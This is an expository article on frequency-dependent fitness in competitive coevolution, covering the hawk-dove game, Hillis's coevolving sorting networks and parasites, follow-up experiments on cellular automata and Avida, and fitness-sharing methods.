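# Frequency-dependent fitness in competitive coevolution: who decides what is selected?

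## What is frequency-dependent fitness?

Frequency-dependent fitness is fitness that changes with how common each type of individual is in a population. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where fitness means reproductive success. For example, animals with a particular colour pattern or way of fighting may have more offspring when that trait is rare than when it is common. The same effect occurs in competitive coevolution, where computer scientists evolve programs, game players or other software agents, in one population or two, and score them by contests with other evolving agents. An agent's fitness therefore depends on which other agents are present at the time.

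### The evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that imitates natural selection. It scores a population of candidate solutions, selects some as parents, and produces offspring that differ from them. In the usual version, which Blair (2018) describes in *Coevolution*, the first population is random, mutation supplies the variation, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used such a loop to evolve programs for a maritime capture-the-flag game between teams of three. Their population is an archive of Python programs, each 500 to 1,700 lines long, which grew from four handwritten ones. To score a program, the system plays it three times against every opponent in a pool and takes a weighted average of the results. It then picks parents, mostly high scorers, with a bonus for programs it has rarely tried. To create variation,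 a large language model (an AI system that generates text and code) receives the parent's code and its results against each opponent and writes a complete new version.

The recipe doesn't specify where the opponents come from. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two similar systems that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, never add evolved programs to the opponent pool. Li and colleagues add each new champion to the pool and weight it heavily, so later programs have to beat it too. A program's score can therefore fall even if its code doesn't change.

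Designers often score by contest because they have no direct way to measure quality. In chess, for example, it is easy to record who won a game, but no one has a formula that computes a player's strength directly. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems like this, where no function for evaluating solutions is known and the algorithm must select based on the combined outcomes of interactions among the evolving entities.

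### Payoff rule and fitness

The payoff rule is the designer's fixed rule for scoring an encounter between two agents. Fitness, which the algorithm computes from payoffs, determines how many copies or offspring an agent gets. In chess, the payoff rule might give one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, and a player's fitness might be their average payoff over a tournament.

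Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, use separate notation for the payoff rule and fitness. Their agents are copies of one language model that differ only in their written instructions, and the twelve founders range from hard-liners to conceders. Two agents at a time negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. The payoff rule is a function m(a_i, a_j) of the two agents. Each receives the share of its own total value that the deal captures, and both receive zero if six messages pass without agreement. An agent's fitness is the average of m over opponents that the algorithm draws from the current population. A hard-liner would therefore have high fitness among conceders but low fitness among other hard-liners, because many of those negotiations would end without agreement.

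Chong and colleagues also compute another average with the same function m, against a panel of opponents that they froze at the start. They use this average only to measure progress, not for selection. Because the panel never changes, an agent's panel score depends on the agent alone. The same payoff rule can therefore yield a fixed score or one that changes, depending on whether the opponents evolve.

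In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and win by making each other crash. A battle among N programs awards N units of fitness at a constant rate, split equally at each instant among the programs still running. In a battle between two programs, each gets 1 if both survive to the end. If one crashes at half-time, the survivor gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, for a total of 1.5. A program's fitness can therefore differ between the two battles even if it runs exactly the same instructions in both.

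In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, each round produces a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The set of opponents stays fixed during a round and grows between rounds. In the system of Chong and colleagues, the opponents can change every generation.

### The formula

Fixed fitness is a number f(x) that depends only on the agent x, so it stays the same whatever the rest of the population is. For example, if a sorting program is always tested on the same lists, the proportion it sorts correctly is a fixed fitness.

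The standard formula for frequency-dependent fitness is

f_i(p) = Σ_j p_j A_ij

Here i is the type whose fitness is being calculated, and j runs over all the types it may meet, including its own. The number p_j is the share of the population that belongs to type j, and p is the list of all these shares, which add up to one. A_ij is the payoff to type i when it meets type j, and Σ_j means the sum over all types j. Fitness is thus the average payoff against an opponent picked at random from the population. The designer writes the table A, which is the payoff rule, and the shares p result from evolution.

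Fixed fitness is a special case of frequency-dependent fitness, a point *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) makes about the field's equations in general. If type i earns the same payoff c against every type, the shares drop out of the sum and f_i is c.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, and this assumption can affect which strategy wins. Hauert (2004), in *Evolutionary dynamics*, considers a strategy that does worse than its rival against every opponent. In a well-mixed population, it quickly dies out. On a star-shaped network, where all contacts run through one central individual, a single newcomer with that strategy takes over the population about 75% of the time, for the payoffs Hauert chose.

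Average payoffs can be negative but offspring counts can't, so modellers convert payoffs to fitness by adding a constant base fitness. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) sets the base at 1 and multiplies the average payoff by s, the strength of selection. When s is near zero, the contests hardly affect who reproduces. As long as s is positive, the type with the higher average payoff also has the higher fitness, so s affects how fast a given mixture of types evolves, but not in which direction.

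### Hawks and doves

The mathematics belongs to evolutionary game theory, which applies game theory to evolving populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the reasoning back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who argued in 1930 that many species have about as many males as females because members of the scarcer sex can expect more grandchildren. Maynard Smith and Price brought the approach into wide use with *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), in which they tried to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight without using them. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs.

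Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Two of these, Hawk and Mouse, are enough to show frequency-dependent fitness. A Hawk always fights dangerously until it is hurt or its opponent leaves. A Mouse never fights dangerously and retreats at once if its opponent does. In a population almost entirely of Mice, the average payoff per contest was 80.0 for a Hawk and 29.0 for a Mouse, but in a population almost entirely of Hawks, it was −19.5 for a Hawk and 19.5 for a Mouse.

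Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the two-strategy version that textbooks now use. Two animals compete for a prize. A hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove displays but retreats if its opponent escalates. If the prize adds 2 to fitness and an injury subtracts 4, two hawks that meet average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each, because each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves average 1 each.

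| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

Now let p be the share of hawks, so that 1 − p is the share of doves. The formula gives

hawks: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

doves: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

The hawks' advantage is the difference, 1 − 2p. It is positive when hawks make up less than half of the population, zero at one half, and negative above that.

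| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff | Mean payoff of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (for a first hawk) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.62 |

A type's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's mean fitness. Consider two populations with the same payoff table and a base fitness of 2. In one generation, selection raises the hawks' share from 10% to about 12.4% in the first population and lowers it from 90% to about 84.8% in the second.

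The payoff table determines the proportion of hawks at which the population balances. Maynard Smith and Parker show that this proportion is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury. Doubling the cost to 8, for example, makes hawks level off at a quarter of the population. If the prize is worth more than the cost of injury, hawks do better than doves at every frequency. If it is worth less, whether selection favours hawks also depends on how common they currently are.

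The last column shows that selection can lower a population's mean payoff. The mean payoff is 1 − 2p², which is 1 when everyone is a dove and 0.5 at the balance point. A population that starts with a few hawks among doves therefore loses almost half of its mean payoff, and selection drives the decline at every step. Each new hawk gains by taking prizes that doves would have shared. Hawks spread as long as their payoff is higher than that of the doves around them, even if the population's mean payoff is lower than before.

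Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) argue in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* that in many evolving systems, evolution does not maximise any single quantity. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" predicts that mean fitness rises steadily, but it assumes that fitness values are constant. Sewall Wright, who introduced the metaphor of evolution as a climb up a fixed fitness landscape, recognised that the metaphor fails when fitness is frequency-dependent. A designer who hopes that coevolution will raise some measure of quality therefore has to show that it does so in the case at hand.

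### When rarity helps and when it hurts

Hawks do best when they are rare. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, which means that a type's advantage over the others shrinks as the type spreads. Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006), in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, give the example of the damselfly *Ischnura elegans*, whose females come in three forms. Males probably learn to look for the common form and harass it, so those females lay fewer eggs. Females of a rare form escape much of the harassment and lay more. No form can crowd out the others for long, because a form becomes easier for males to find as it spreads.

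Under positive frequency dependence, a type's advantage grows as it spreads. Sinervo and Calsbeek include warning coloration among their cases. A bird that has tasted one foul insect with red and black bands avoids similar insects, so each banded insect benefits from having many look-alikes. Birds have not yet learned to avoid an insect with a new pattern. If two types each earn 1 against their own kind and 0 against the other, the formula gives them fitnesses of p and 1 − p, and whichever type starts with more than half of the population takes over. The outcome therefore depends on the starting mix, whereas in the hawk–dove game the population reaches the same balance from any mixed start.

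Both definitions concern a type's advantage over the other types, so its payoff alone can suggest the wrong sign of frequency dependence. As doves become more common, their payoff, 1 − p, rises, but the hawks' payoff rises three times as fast. The doves' advantage therefore falls, so the dependence is negative for doves, as it is for hawks.

### Relative selection and relative scoring

Many evolutionary algorithms select by comparison even when nothing coevolves. Tournament selection draws a few agents at random and copies the one with the best score. Rank selection sorts the population by score and gives higher-ranked agents more offspring. Competitive coevolution differs because an agent's score itself, and not only its chance of being selected, depends on the evolving opponents it faces.

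Suppose three sorting programs correctly sort 90, 70 and 40 lists from a fixed set of 100. Under tournament selection, how many copies the program that scores 70 leaves depends on the rest of the population. Among programs that score 40, it wins nearly every tournament and leaves many copies, while among programs that score 90 it leaves few. But the program that scores 90 ranks above it in any mixture of the three, because the designer's test fixes the ranking and the population affects only how many offspring each rank produces.

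When scores come from contests, the ranking can change with the mix of the population. An algorithm that ranks by average payoff places hawks above doves when 10% of the population are hawks, but below them when 90% are. Chong and colleagues also rank their negotiating agents before choosing which ones to learn from and which to remove. Their system is coevolutionary because the scores they rank come from meetings with current rivals.

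A contest can make fitness depend on the population without changing how agents rank. Suppose that each agent has a strength and that its payoff is its own strength minus its opponent's. An agent's fitness is then its strength minus the population's average strength. Each agent's fitness falls as the population improves, but the stronger of two agents always has the higher fitness. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, call fitness frequency independent when the types can be ranked by who can invade whom, where to invade means to increase from small numbers in a population of the other type. The strength contest is frequency independent by this definition, even though its fitness values change with the population and so are frequency-dependent in the ordinary sense. Hawks and doves can't be ranked this way because each can invade the other. A lone hawk among doves earns 2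 against their 1, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 against their −1. Nor can the types in rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one and loses to another.

The distinction is clear when a designer ranks agents by one fixed score, but less clear when the designer ranks them on several goals at once. Whitacre (2009), in *Evidence of coevolution in multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, found that ranking on several goals can by itself produce a form of coevolutionary dynamics, if the algorithm also changes which solutions it compares with each other.

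The designer of a coevolutionary contest sets the payoff rule, but which agents that rule rewards depends partly on the makeup of the population.

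## How does host–parasite coevolution change the fitness function?

In host–parasite coevolution, the hosts are candidate solutions to a problem, and the parasites are tests that gain fitness when the hosts fail them. Both populations evolve, so a host's fitness changes as the parasites change. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, introduced the method with an experiment on sorting networks.

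### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that puts numbers in order. Each step, or exchange, compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For example, comparing positions 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 sorts any three numbers. The numbers 3, 1, 2 become 2, 1, 3 after the first exchange and 1, 2, 3 after the second, and the third changes nothing.

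Short sorting networks make sorting programs faster and switching circuits simpler. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson found a network of 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that no shorter one existed. Others cut this to 63 exchanges in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and Green reached 60 later in 1969. Dobbelaere, in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, still lists 60 as the record, with a proven lower bound of 57.

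Sorting networks are easy to test because a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also correctly sorts every sequence of numbers. With 16 positions, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s, few enough for a computer to try them all.

A flawed sorting network can still pass most tests. One network sorts any four numbers by comparing positions 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3, swapping any pair that is out of order. Without the last comparison, it still sorts 14 of the 16 sequences of 0s and 1s, and fails only on 1010 and 0101. A test chosen at random from the 16 therefore exposes the flaw only one time in eight.

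### Hillis's experiment without parasites

Hillis scored each network by the percentage of test sequences it sorted correctly, which he estimated from a random sample. The higher-scoring half of the population reproduced. The population contained 65,536 networks on a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrapped around, and each network mated with one nearby.

The score didn't include length, so Hillis kept the networks short through how they inherited exchanges. Each network had 60 places for exchanges and carried two copies of each place, much as animals carry chromosomes in pairs. The network performed an exchange once if the two copies agreed and performed both exchanges if they differed, so its total length was between 60 and 120. A network that needed both exchanges at one place could pass on only one of them, and its offspring often sorted badly. Hillis also gave the starting population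 the 32 exchanges that most of the best known networks begin with, so matching the record required evolving the other 28.

In runs of up to 5,000 generations, one good network, or a few equally good ones, usually appeared early and spread through most of the population. When there were several, each took over one area of the grid, and crosses between them at the borders failed. Progress then usually stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges, the same number as Bose and Nelson's.

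Hillis saw that the population was stuck at local optima, solutions it could improve only by first making them worse. He also saw that most of the testing was wasted, because after a few generations nearly all the surviving networks passed most of the tests. For example, a network that fails on 1% of sequences passes ten random tests in a row about 90% of the time, so it usually gets the same score as a perfect network.

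### Hillis's experiment with parasites

Hillis then let the tests evolve as a second population, the parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences. Each network took the tests of the parasite at its own location. The network's score depended on how many it passed, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed. Parasites reproduced and mutated by the same procedure as networks.

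With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's. The population didn't get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations.

Hillis explained the gain in two ways. If a flawed network becomes common, parasites with a sequence that it fails on can score in many places, so they spread and the network's fitness falls. Hillis called this a "frequency selective fitness function" because it makes large numbers of networks less likely to share the same flawed design. Testing also became more efficient. A test that every network passes gives its parasite no score, so selection removes it and keeps tests that some networks still fail. A few of these tests are more informative about a network than the same number of random ones.

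*Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* describes the parasite population as a way to sample the most difficult tests at every stage of the search. It also points out that finding a correct network and finding a hard sequence are very different tasks. If the parasites become so difficult that every network fails every test, all networks score the same and selection can't distinguish between them.

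### One cycle of spread, attack and replacement

Let A_ij be the share of parasite j's tests that network i passes. If p_i is the share of networks of type i, q_j is the share of parasites of type j, and every network is equally likely to meet every parasite, then

fitness of network i: Σ_j q_j A_ij

fitness of parasite j: Σ_i p_i (1 − A_ij)

The table A never changes, because a given network either sorts a given sequence or doesn't. Unlike a hawk's, a network's fitness doesn't depend directly on the shares p in its own population. A common network loses fitness only after the parasites have adapted to it.

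Consider two flawed networks, X and Y. Parasite x carries a sequence that only X fails on, and parasite y carries one that only Y fails on. X's fitness is then the share of parasite y, and Y's fitness is the share of parasite x. Suppose X has spread to 80% of the networks while the parasites are still evenly split. If each type grows in proportion to its fitness, as in the hawk–dove example, the next generations look like this:

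| Generation | Share of network X | Share of parasite x | Fitness of X | Fitness of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 6% | 94% | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first both networks are equally fit, but parasite x scores 0.8 and parasite y only 0.2, because most networks are X. Parasite x spreads, X's fitness drops, and Y replaces X. By generation 4 nearly all networks are Y, so parasite y spreads next and the cycle reverses. A rare network gains an advantage only after the parasites change, whereas a rare hawk has one immediately. In generation 3, for example, X is rare but still has low fitness because most parasites are still x.

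This cycle doesn't improve sorting, because X and Y only take turns. Suppose mutation produces a network Z that sorts both sequences. Its fitness is 1 whatever the mix of parasites, while the fitnesses of X and Y always add up to 1, so Z spreads. If Z fails on a third sequence, a parasite with that sequence will spread once it appears, so only a network that sorts every sequence is safe from all parasites. Hillis described "successive waves of epidemic and immunity" that kept the population changing.

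### Which ingredient did the work?

Hillis reported the best network from each method, but not how often each method succeeded. The parasites also changed several things at once. They made the tests adapt to the networks, kept the population diverse, and reduced the computation each generation needed, which made longer runs practical.

Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) compared methods on a simpler problem, in which the hosts are formulas that have to match a target surface and the possible tests are 676 points on that surface. They ran each method 20 times. When they tested every formula on all 676 points, no run found a correct formula. With a few coevolving tests per formula, 9 runs did, and with a few random tests, 7 did. This difference is too small to show that coevolution helped. Pagie and Hogeweg concluded that using few tests helps the search, because a formula can get some points right first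 and others later.

In *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, Williams (2004) repeated the comparison with 50 runs per method and added two methods. All five used a 50 by 50 grid of hosts, and each host competed with its eight neighbours to reproduce. The coevolutionary methods also placed one parasite, a single point on the surface, in each cell. A run succeeded if, within 500 generations, it produced a formula that was within 0.01 of the target at all 676 points and survived for at least 50 generations.

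| Method | Tests for each host | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | the 9 nearest parasites | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Coevolution with global evaluation | all 2,500 parasites | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Random evaluation | 9 random points | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Resource sharing | all 676 points, with credit for each point split among the hosts that solve it | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Complete evaluation | all 676 points | 0 of 50 |

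Letting the tests evolve raised the success rate from 14% to 78% with nine tests per host, and from zero to 52% with hundreds or thousands. Using fewer tests also helped, but much less. Evolving tests therefore seem to matter more than Pagie and Hogeweg's results suggested.

The two studies disagree partly because their runs began differently. Pagie and Hogeweg started every parasite at the same point, while Williams scattered them at random. When Williams used the single starting point, coevolution succeeded about as often as in the original study (45%). That is still about three times Williams's rate for random tests. Williams couldn't explain why random tests had succeeded in 35% of the original runs.

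Diversity can't be the whole explanation either. Williams measured how evenly each population was divided among kinds of host that solve different sets of points. Under coevolution, this diversity stayed high until a correct formula took over. When one kind of host started to spread, the parasites moved to the points it got wrong. Resource sharing kept diversity almost as high but succeeded in only 12% of runs.

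### Evidence of targeted attack

Pagie and Mitchell (2002) examined the attacks more directly in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. Their hosts were cellular automata, rows of 149 cells that repeatedly updated by a shared rule. The rule set each cell to 0 or 1 based on its own state and the states of the three cells on either side. The task was to turn the whole row to 1s if most cells started as 1s, and to 0s if most started as 0s. This is hard because each cell's update depends on only seven of the 149 cells.

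Evolution usually finds three kinds of strategy, one after another. Default strategies always give the same answer and are right about half the time. Block-expanding strategies give one answer unless the row contains a long enough run of the other digit, which then spreads over the whole row. They are right 55% to 72% of the time. Particle strategies pass signals along the row and are right at least 72% of the time.

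Pagie and Mitchell ran two versions of their experiment 100 times each, on a grid of 30 by 30 automata. Both versions scored each automaton on only nine starting rows. One version used new random rows every generation, and in the other the rows evolved as parasites. Particle strategies evolved in 2 runs with random rows and in 86 with coevolving rows.

While block-expanding automata were common, many of the parasites contained what Pagie and Mitchell call deceptive blocks. For example, a row of mostly 0s would include an unusually long run of 1s, and a block-expanding automaton would wrongly turn the whole row to 1s. Particle strategies don't make this mistake, so the parasites gave them an advantage.

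To test this explanation, Pagie and Mitchell let the parasites evolve only the proportion of 1s. The computer placed the digits at random, so deceptive blocks couldn't evolve. Particle strategies appeared in 23 of 100 runs, so the parasites' patterns account for most of the gain. The improvement from 2 to 23 probably came from parasites changing the proportion of 1s, and so the difficulty of the rows, as the automata improved.

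The targeted attacks also reduced accuracy on ordinary random rows. In successful runs, the best particle strategies averaged 76% on these rows, compared with 80% when the parasites evolved only the proportion of 1s. The averages come from different numbers of runs, 86 and 23, but Pagie and Mitchell give a plausible reason for the gap. Automata that evolve against unusual rows become good at those rows, partly by getting worse at typical ones.

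### The role of spatial structure

Hillis, Williams, and Pagie and Mitchell all put their populations on grids, where a parasite can specialise in the hosts around it. In *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization* (Pagie and Hogeweg, 2001), automata coevolving with rows on a grid became good classifiers. When Pagie and Hogeweg mixed the populations in the same model so that no spatial patterns could form, the automata gave the same answer to every row.

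Mixed populations in this task tend to cycle much as X and Y do. If most automata always answer 0, rows with a majority of 1s defeat them and spread. Automata that always answer 1 then take over, and rows with a majority of 0s spread in turn. On a grid, different areas can be at different stages of the cycle. An automaton that spreads from one area to another meets different parasites, so always giving the same answer is less likely to work everywhere.

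Williams's results are consistent with this, since coevolution succeeded in 78% of runs with local parasites and in 52% when every host faced all the parasites. With global evaluation, groups of parasites kept returning to points that hosts had once solved but no longer could. Williams attributes the lower success rate to the parasites' inability to target particular local hosts. But global evaluation also raised the number of tests per host from nine to 2,500, and using many tests can itself hurt performance on this problem.

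In *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*, Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024) coevolved 16-input sorting networks without a grid, testing every network against every parasite. They found networks that sorted all the parasites' sequences, but progress stalled at just over 70 exchanges, compared with Hillis's 61. The missing grid may not be the reason, since they also used populations of only hundreds, gave each network one parent instead of two, and didn't supply the first 32 exchanges.

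### Parasites and complexity in digital organisms

Coevolution can also work without a grid. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used well-mixed populations in Avida, where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to obtain the resource it needed to reproduce. The simplest functions need one basic logic operation, and the most complex, called EQU, needs five, but hosts gained nothing extra for performing a harder function. A parasite could infect a host only if they had a function in common, and the parasite then took 80% of the host's processing time. The first hosts and parasites could perform only one of the simplest functions.

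In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. In an earlier Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues chose to reward harder functions with more processing time, and EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In Zaman and colleagues' experiment, complex functions had an advantage only because parasites had made the simpler ones dangerous.

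Zaman and colleagues suggest that the parasites did this by keeping a "memory" of earlier hosts. An average parasite could perform several functions, often four or five, including some that hosts had already abandoned. A host that returned to an old function was therefore still likely to be infected, while one that evolved a new function, usually a more complex one, could escape. In the cycle between X and Y, by contrast, each network becomes safe again once the parasites have switched to the other.

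Several controls tested this explanation:

- When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that never had any.
- In a "challenge" version, they repeatedly picked one resistant host and then one parasite that could infect it. This removed the diverse parasite population, and hosts became no more complex than without parasites.
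- When they froze the mix of parasites as it stood halfway through an earlier run, hosts became more complex than without parasites, but less complex than with coevolving ones.
- When they replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run, the result again fell between the two. These parasites changed over time, but didn't respond to the hosts they were infecting.

The last two controls suggest that hard and varied tests help, but that tests which respond to the current hosts help more. The frozen parasites provide better evidence than the replayed parasites, which hosts drove extinct in 30 populations, leaving many of those hosts without parasites for part of the experiment.

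Parasites can favour simpler hosts as well as more complex ones. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU, the hosts quickly escaped by switching to simpler functions, and average complexity fell. It levelled off at about the same value as in populations that had started simple, well above that in populations without parasites. The payoff rule was the same in both experiments, but selection at first favoured simpler hosts in one and more complex hosts in the other because the parasites started with different functions.

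Coevolution also changed the effects of mutations. In hosts that had evolved with parasites, single mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved alone. These hosts were more likely to have descendants that escaped infection.

### A standard outside the contest

In Hillis's experiment, the parasites affected which networks reproduced, but a network was correct only if it sorted all 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s, whichever parasites were present. Hillis could therefore compare his 61-exchange network with Green's, even though the two had never competed. Williams similarly used the full set of 676 points to check hosts that faced only nine parasites at a time.

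The automata also have an outside standard, because every row of 149 digits has a majority. But there are 2¹⁴⁹ possible rows, so Pagie and Mitchell had to estimate accuracy from a sample. Many games, including chess, have no such standard.

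## How does fitness sharing make common strategies worth less?

Hillis's parasites penalised a common flaw only after they had adapted to it, whereas fitness sharing penalises common strategies immediately. This scoring method divides a reward among all the agents that earn it, so each agent's share shrinks as more agents earn it. The designer adds this frequency dependence deliberately, usually to stop one good solution from taking over the population. Fitness sharing works even for problems without opponents.

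### Sharing among similar individuals

Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit fitness sharing to John Holland and an improved version to Goldberg and Richardson. The method imitates ecology, where the animals in a niche have to share its limited food and space. In an evolutionary algorithm, a niche is the region around one good solution, and the resource is the fitness the solution earns.

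Goldberg and Richardson's formula is

f′_i = f_i / m_i

Here f_i is the raw fitness of individual i, its score before sharing, and f′_i is its shared fitness. The niche count m_i is roughly how many individuals resemble i. The algorithm computes it by adding up 1 − d/σ for every individual, including i itself, whose distance d from i is less than σ. The designer chooses the similarity radius σ and the distance measure. For strings of 0s and 1s, distance is usually the number of positions where two strings differ.

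Suppose the radius is 0.1 and an individual has a raw fitness of 10. The population contains three exact copies of it and two individuals at a distance of 0.05. The individual and its copies each add 1 to the niche count, and the other two each add 0.5, for a total of 5. The individual's shared fitness is therefore 10/5 = 2.

For example, a population of 90 individuals might occupy two niches, one worth 10 and the other worth 5. The niches are further apart than the radius, and the individuals within each are identical. With 45 in each niche, an individual's shared fitness is 10/45, or about 0.22, in the first and 5/45, or about 0.11, in the second, so the first niche grows. With 80 in the first and 10 in the second, shared fitness is 0.125 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the second grows. The population settles at 60 and 30, where every individual has a shared fitness of one sixth.

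Fitness sharing can bring the population to equilibrium very quickly. The first niche has a total fitness of 10 and the second has 5, however many individuals live in each. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their shared fitness, the first niche produces two thirds of the next generation on average, from any starting mix that contains both. Without sharing, individuals in the first niche would always have twice as many offspring as those in the second. Starting from 45 individuals each, the second niche would average less than one individual after seven generations.

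Chance can still empty a niche in a small population. One of Sareni and Krähenbühl's test problems has five peaks, with heights from 1.0 down to 0.25. In a population of 30, the lowest peak should hold about two individuals. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared three ways of picking parents, with mutation switched off so that it couldn't restore a lost peak. In short runs with 30 individuals, two of the three failed to keep all the peaks. The best method kept each individual's number of copies closest to the expected number.

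The radius also affects the result, even when the raw values stay at 10 and 5. If the two niches in the example are three quarters of a radius apart, each individual counts as a quarter of a neighbour to everyone in the other niche, and the balance moves from 60 and 30 to 70 and 20. If they are half a radius apart or less, the second niche dies out, because even a lone individual there has to share with everyone in the first niche.

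A designer often can't know the right radius in advance, because it depends on how far apart the good solutions are. Using one radius for the whole population also assumes that the good solutions are about evenly spaced. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the method's major flaw.

### Niches without a similarity measure

Implicit fitness sharing doesn't use the radius. It comes from a model of the immune system by Forrest, Perelson and Smith, in which a population of antibodies evolves to recognise a fixed set of antigens, the foreign molecules an immune system has to detect. Forrest, Javornik and colleagues (1993) describe the model and a series of experiments with it in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System*.

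Antibodies and antigens are both strings of 64 digits, each 0 or 1. An antibody matches an antigen at every position where their digits differ, so an antibody of all 0s perfectly matches an antigen of all 1s. The scoring has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks an antigen at random.
2. It draws a random sample of antibodies, typically 30 out of 100.
3. The antibody in the sample that matches best adds its number of matching positions to its fitness. The others get nothing.
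4. The algorithm repeats this many times, typically three times for every antibody in the population.

Nothing in these steps measures how similar two antibodies are. They reduce each other's fitness only if they compete for the same antigens.

In one experiment, half of the antigens were all 0s and half were all 1s, but 99% of the antibodies were all 1s. The few all-0 antibodies had almost no competition. A single all-0 antibody among 100 wins whenever the antigen is all 1s and the sample includes that antibody, which happens for 15% of the antigens drawn. The other 99 divide the wins against the all-0 antigens, so each wins against about half a percent of the antigens drawn. The rare antibody therefore receives roughly 30 times as much fitness as a common one. The population returned to an even split in fewer than 10 generations.

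When Forrest and colleagues used three antigens in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, the antibodies evolved from a random start to similar proportions, much as the individuals in the earlier example split between niches worth 10 and 5. The method could also maintain separate groups for two antigens that differed at only one position, which explicit sharing would tend to treat as one niche unless the radius was very small.

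Population size limits how many niches can last. With 100 antibodies, some runs still had perfect matches for five different antigens after 500 generations, but none of the 50 runs with six antigens did.

The designer still has to choose the sample size, which can determine what kind of antibody evolves. Forrest and colleagues showed this with three antigens of 66 positions each. A specialist matches one antigen at all 66 positions and the other two at 22 each, an average of 36.7. A generalist matches every antigen at 44 positions. With samples of two antibodies, only generalists evolved. With samples of six, generalists and specialists coexisted, and with seven or more the specialists took over. A small sample often lacks the specialist for the antigen being matched, so a generalist can win with 44 matches, but a large sample usually contains that specialist, which wins with 66.

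### Sharing the value of a win

Rosin and Belew brought sharing to competitive coevolution in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). In ordinary host–parasite scoring, a host gets the same credit for beating any parasite. Under their competitive fitness sharing, beating parasite j is worth 1/N_j, where N_j is the number of hosts that beat it:

fitness of host i = the sum of 1/N_j over all the parasites j that i beats

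For example, suppose hosts A, B and C each beat parasites 1 and 2, while host D beats only parasite 3.

| Host | Parasites it beats | Plain score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Fitness sharing moves host D from last place to first. If the algorithm picks four parents at random in proportion to their scores, the chance that it never picks D falls from 54% to 20%. D's advantage disappears as its descendants spread. In a population of 90 hosts, each like A or D, the two kinds balance when 60 are like A and 30 are like D, because the A-like hosts split two points and the D-like hosts split one.

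Keeping D is useful because no other host can beat parasite 3. If D and A reproduce together, one of their offspring may inherit both abilities and beat all three parasites. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, say the reason for sharing is that an unusual host's ability to beat an opponent spreads through the population until all later hosts have it. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, adds that sharing makes the hosts less likely to face a parasite none of them can beat.

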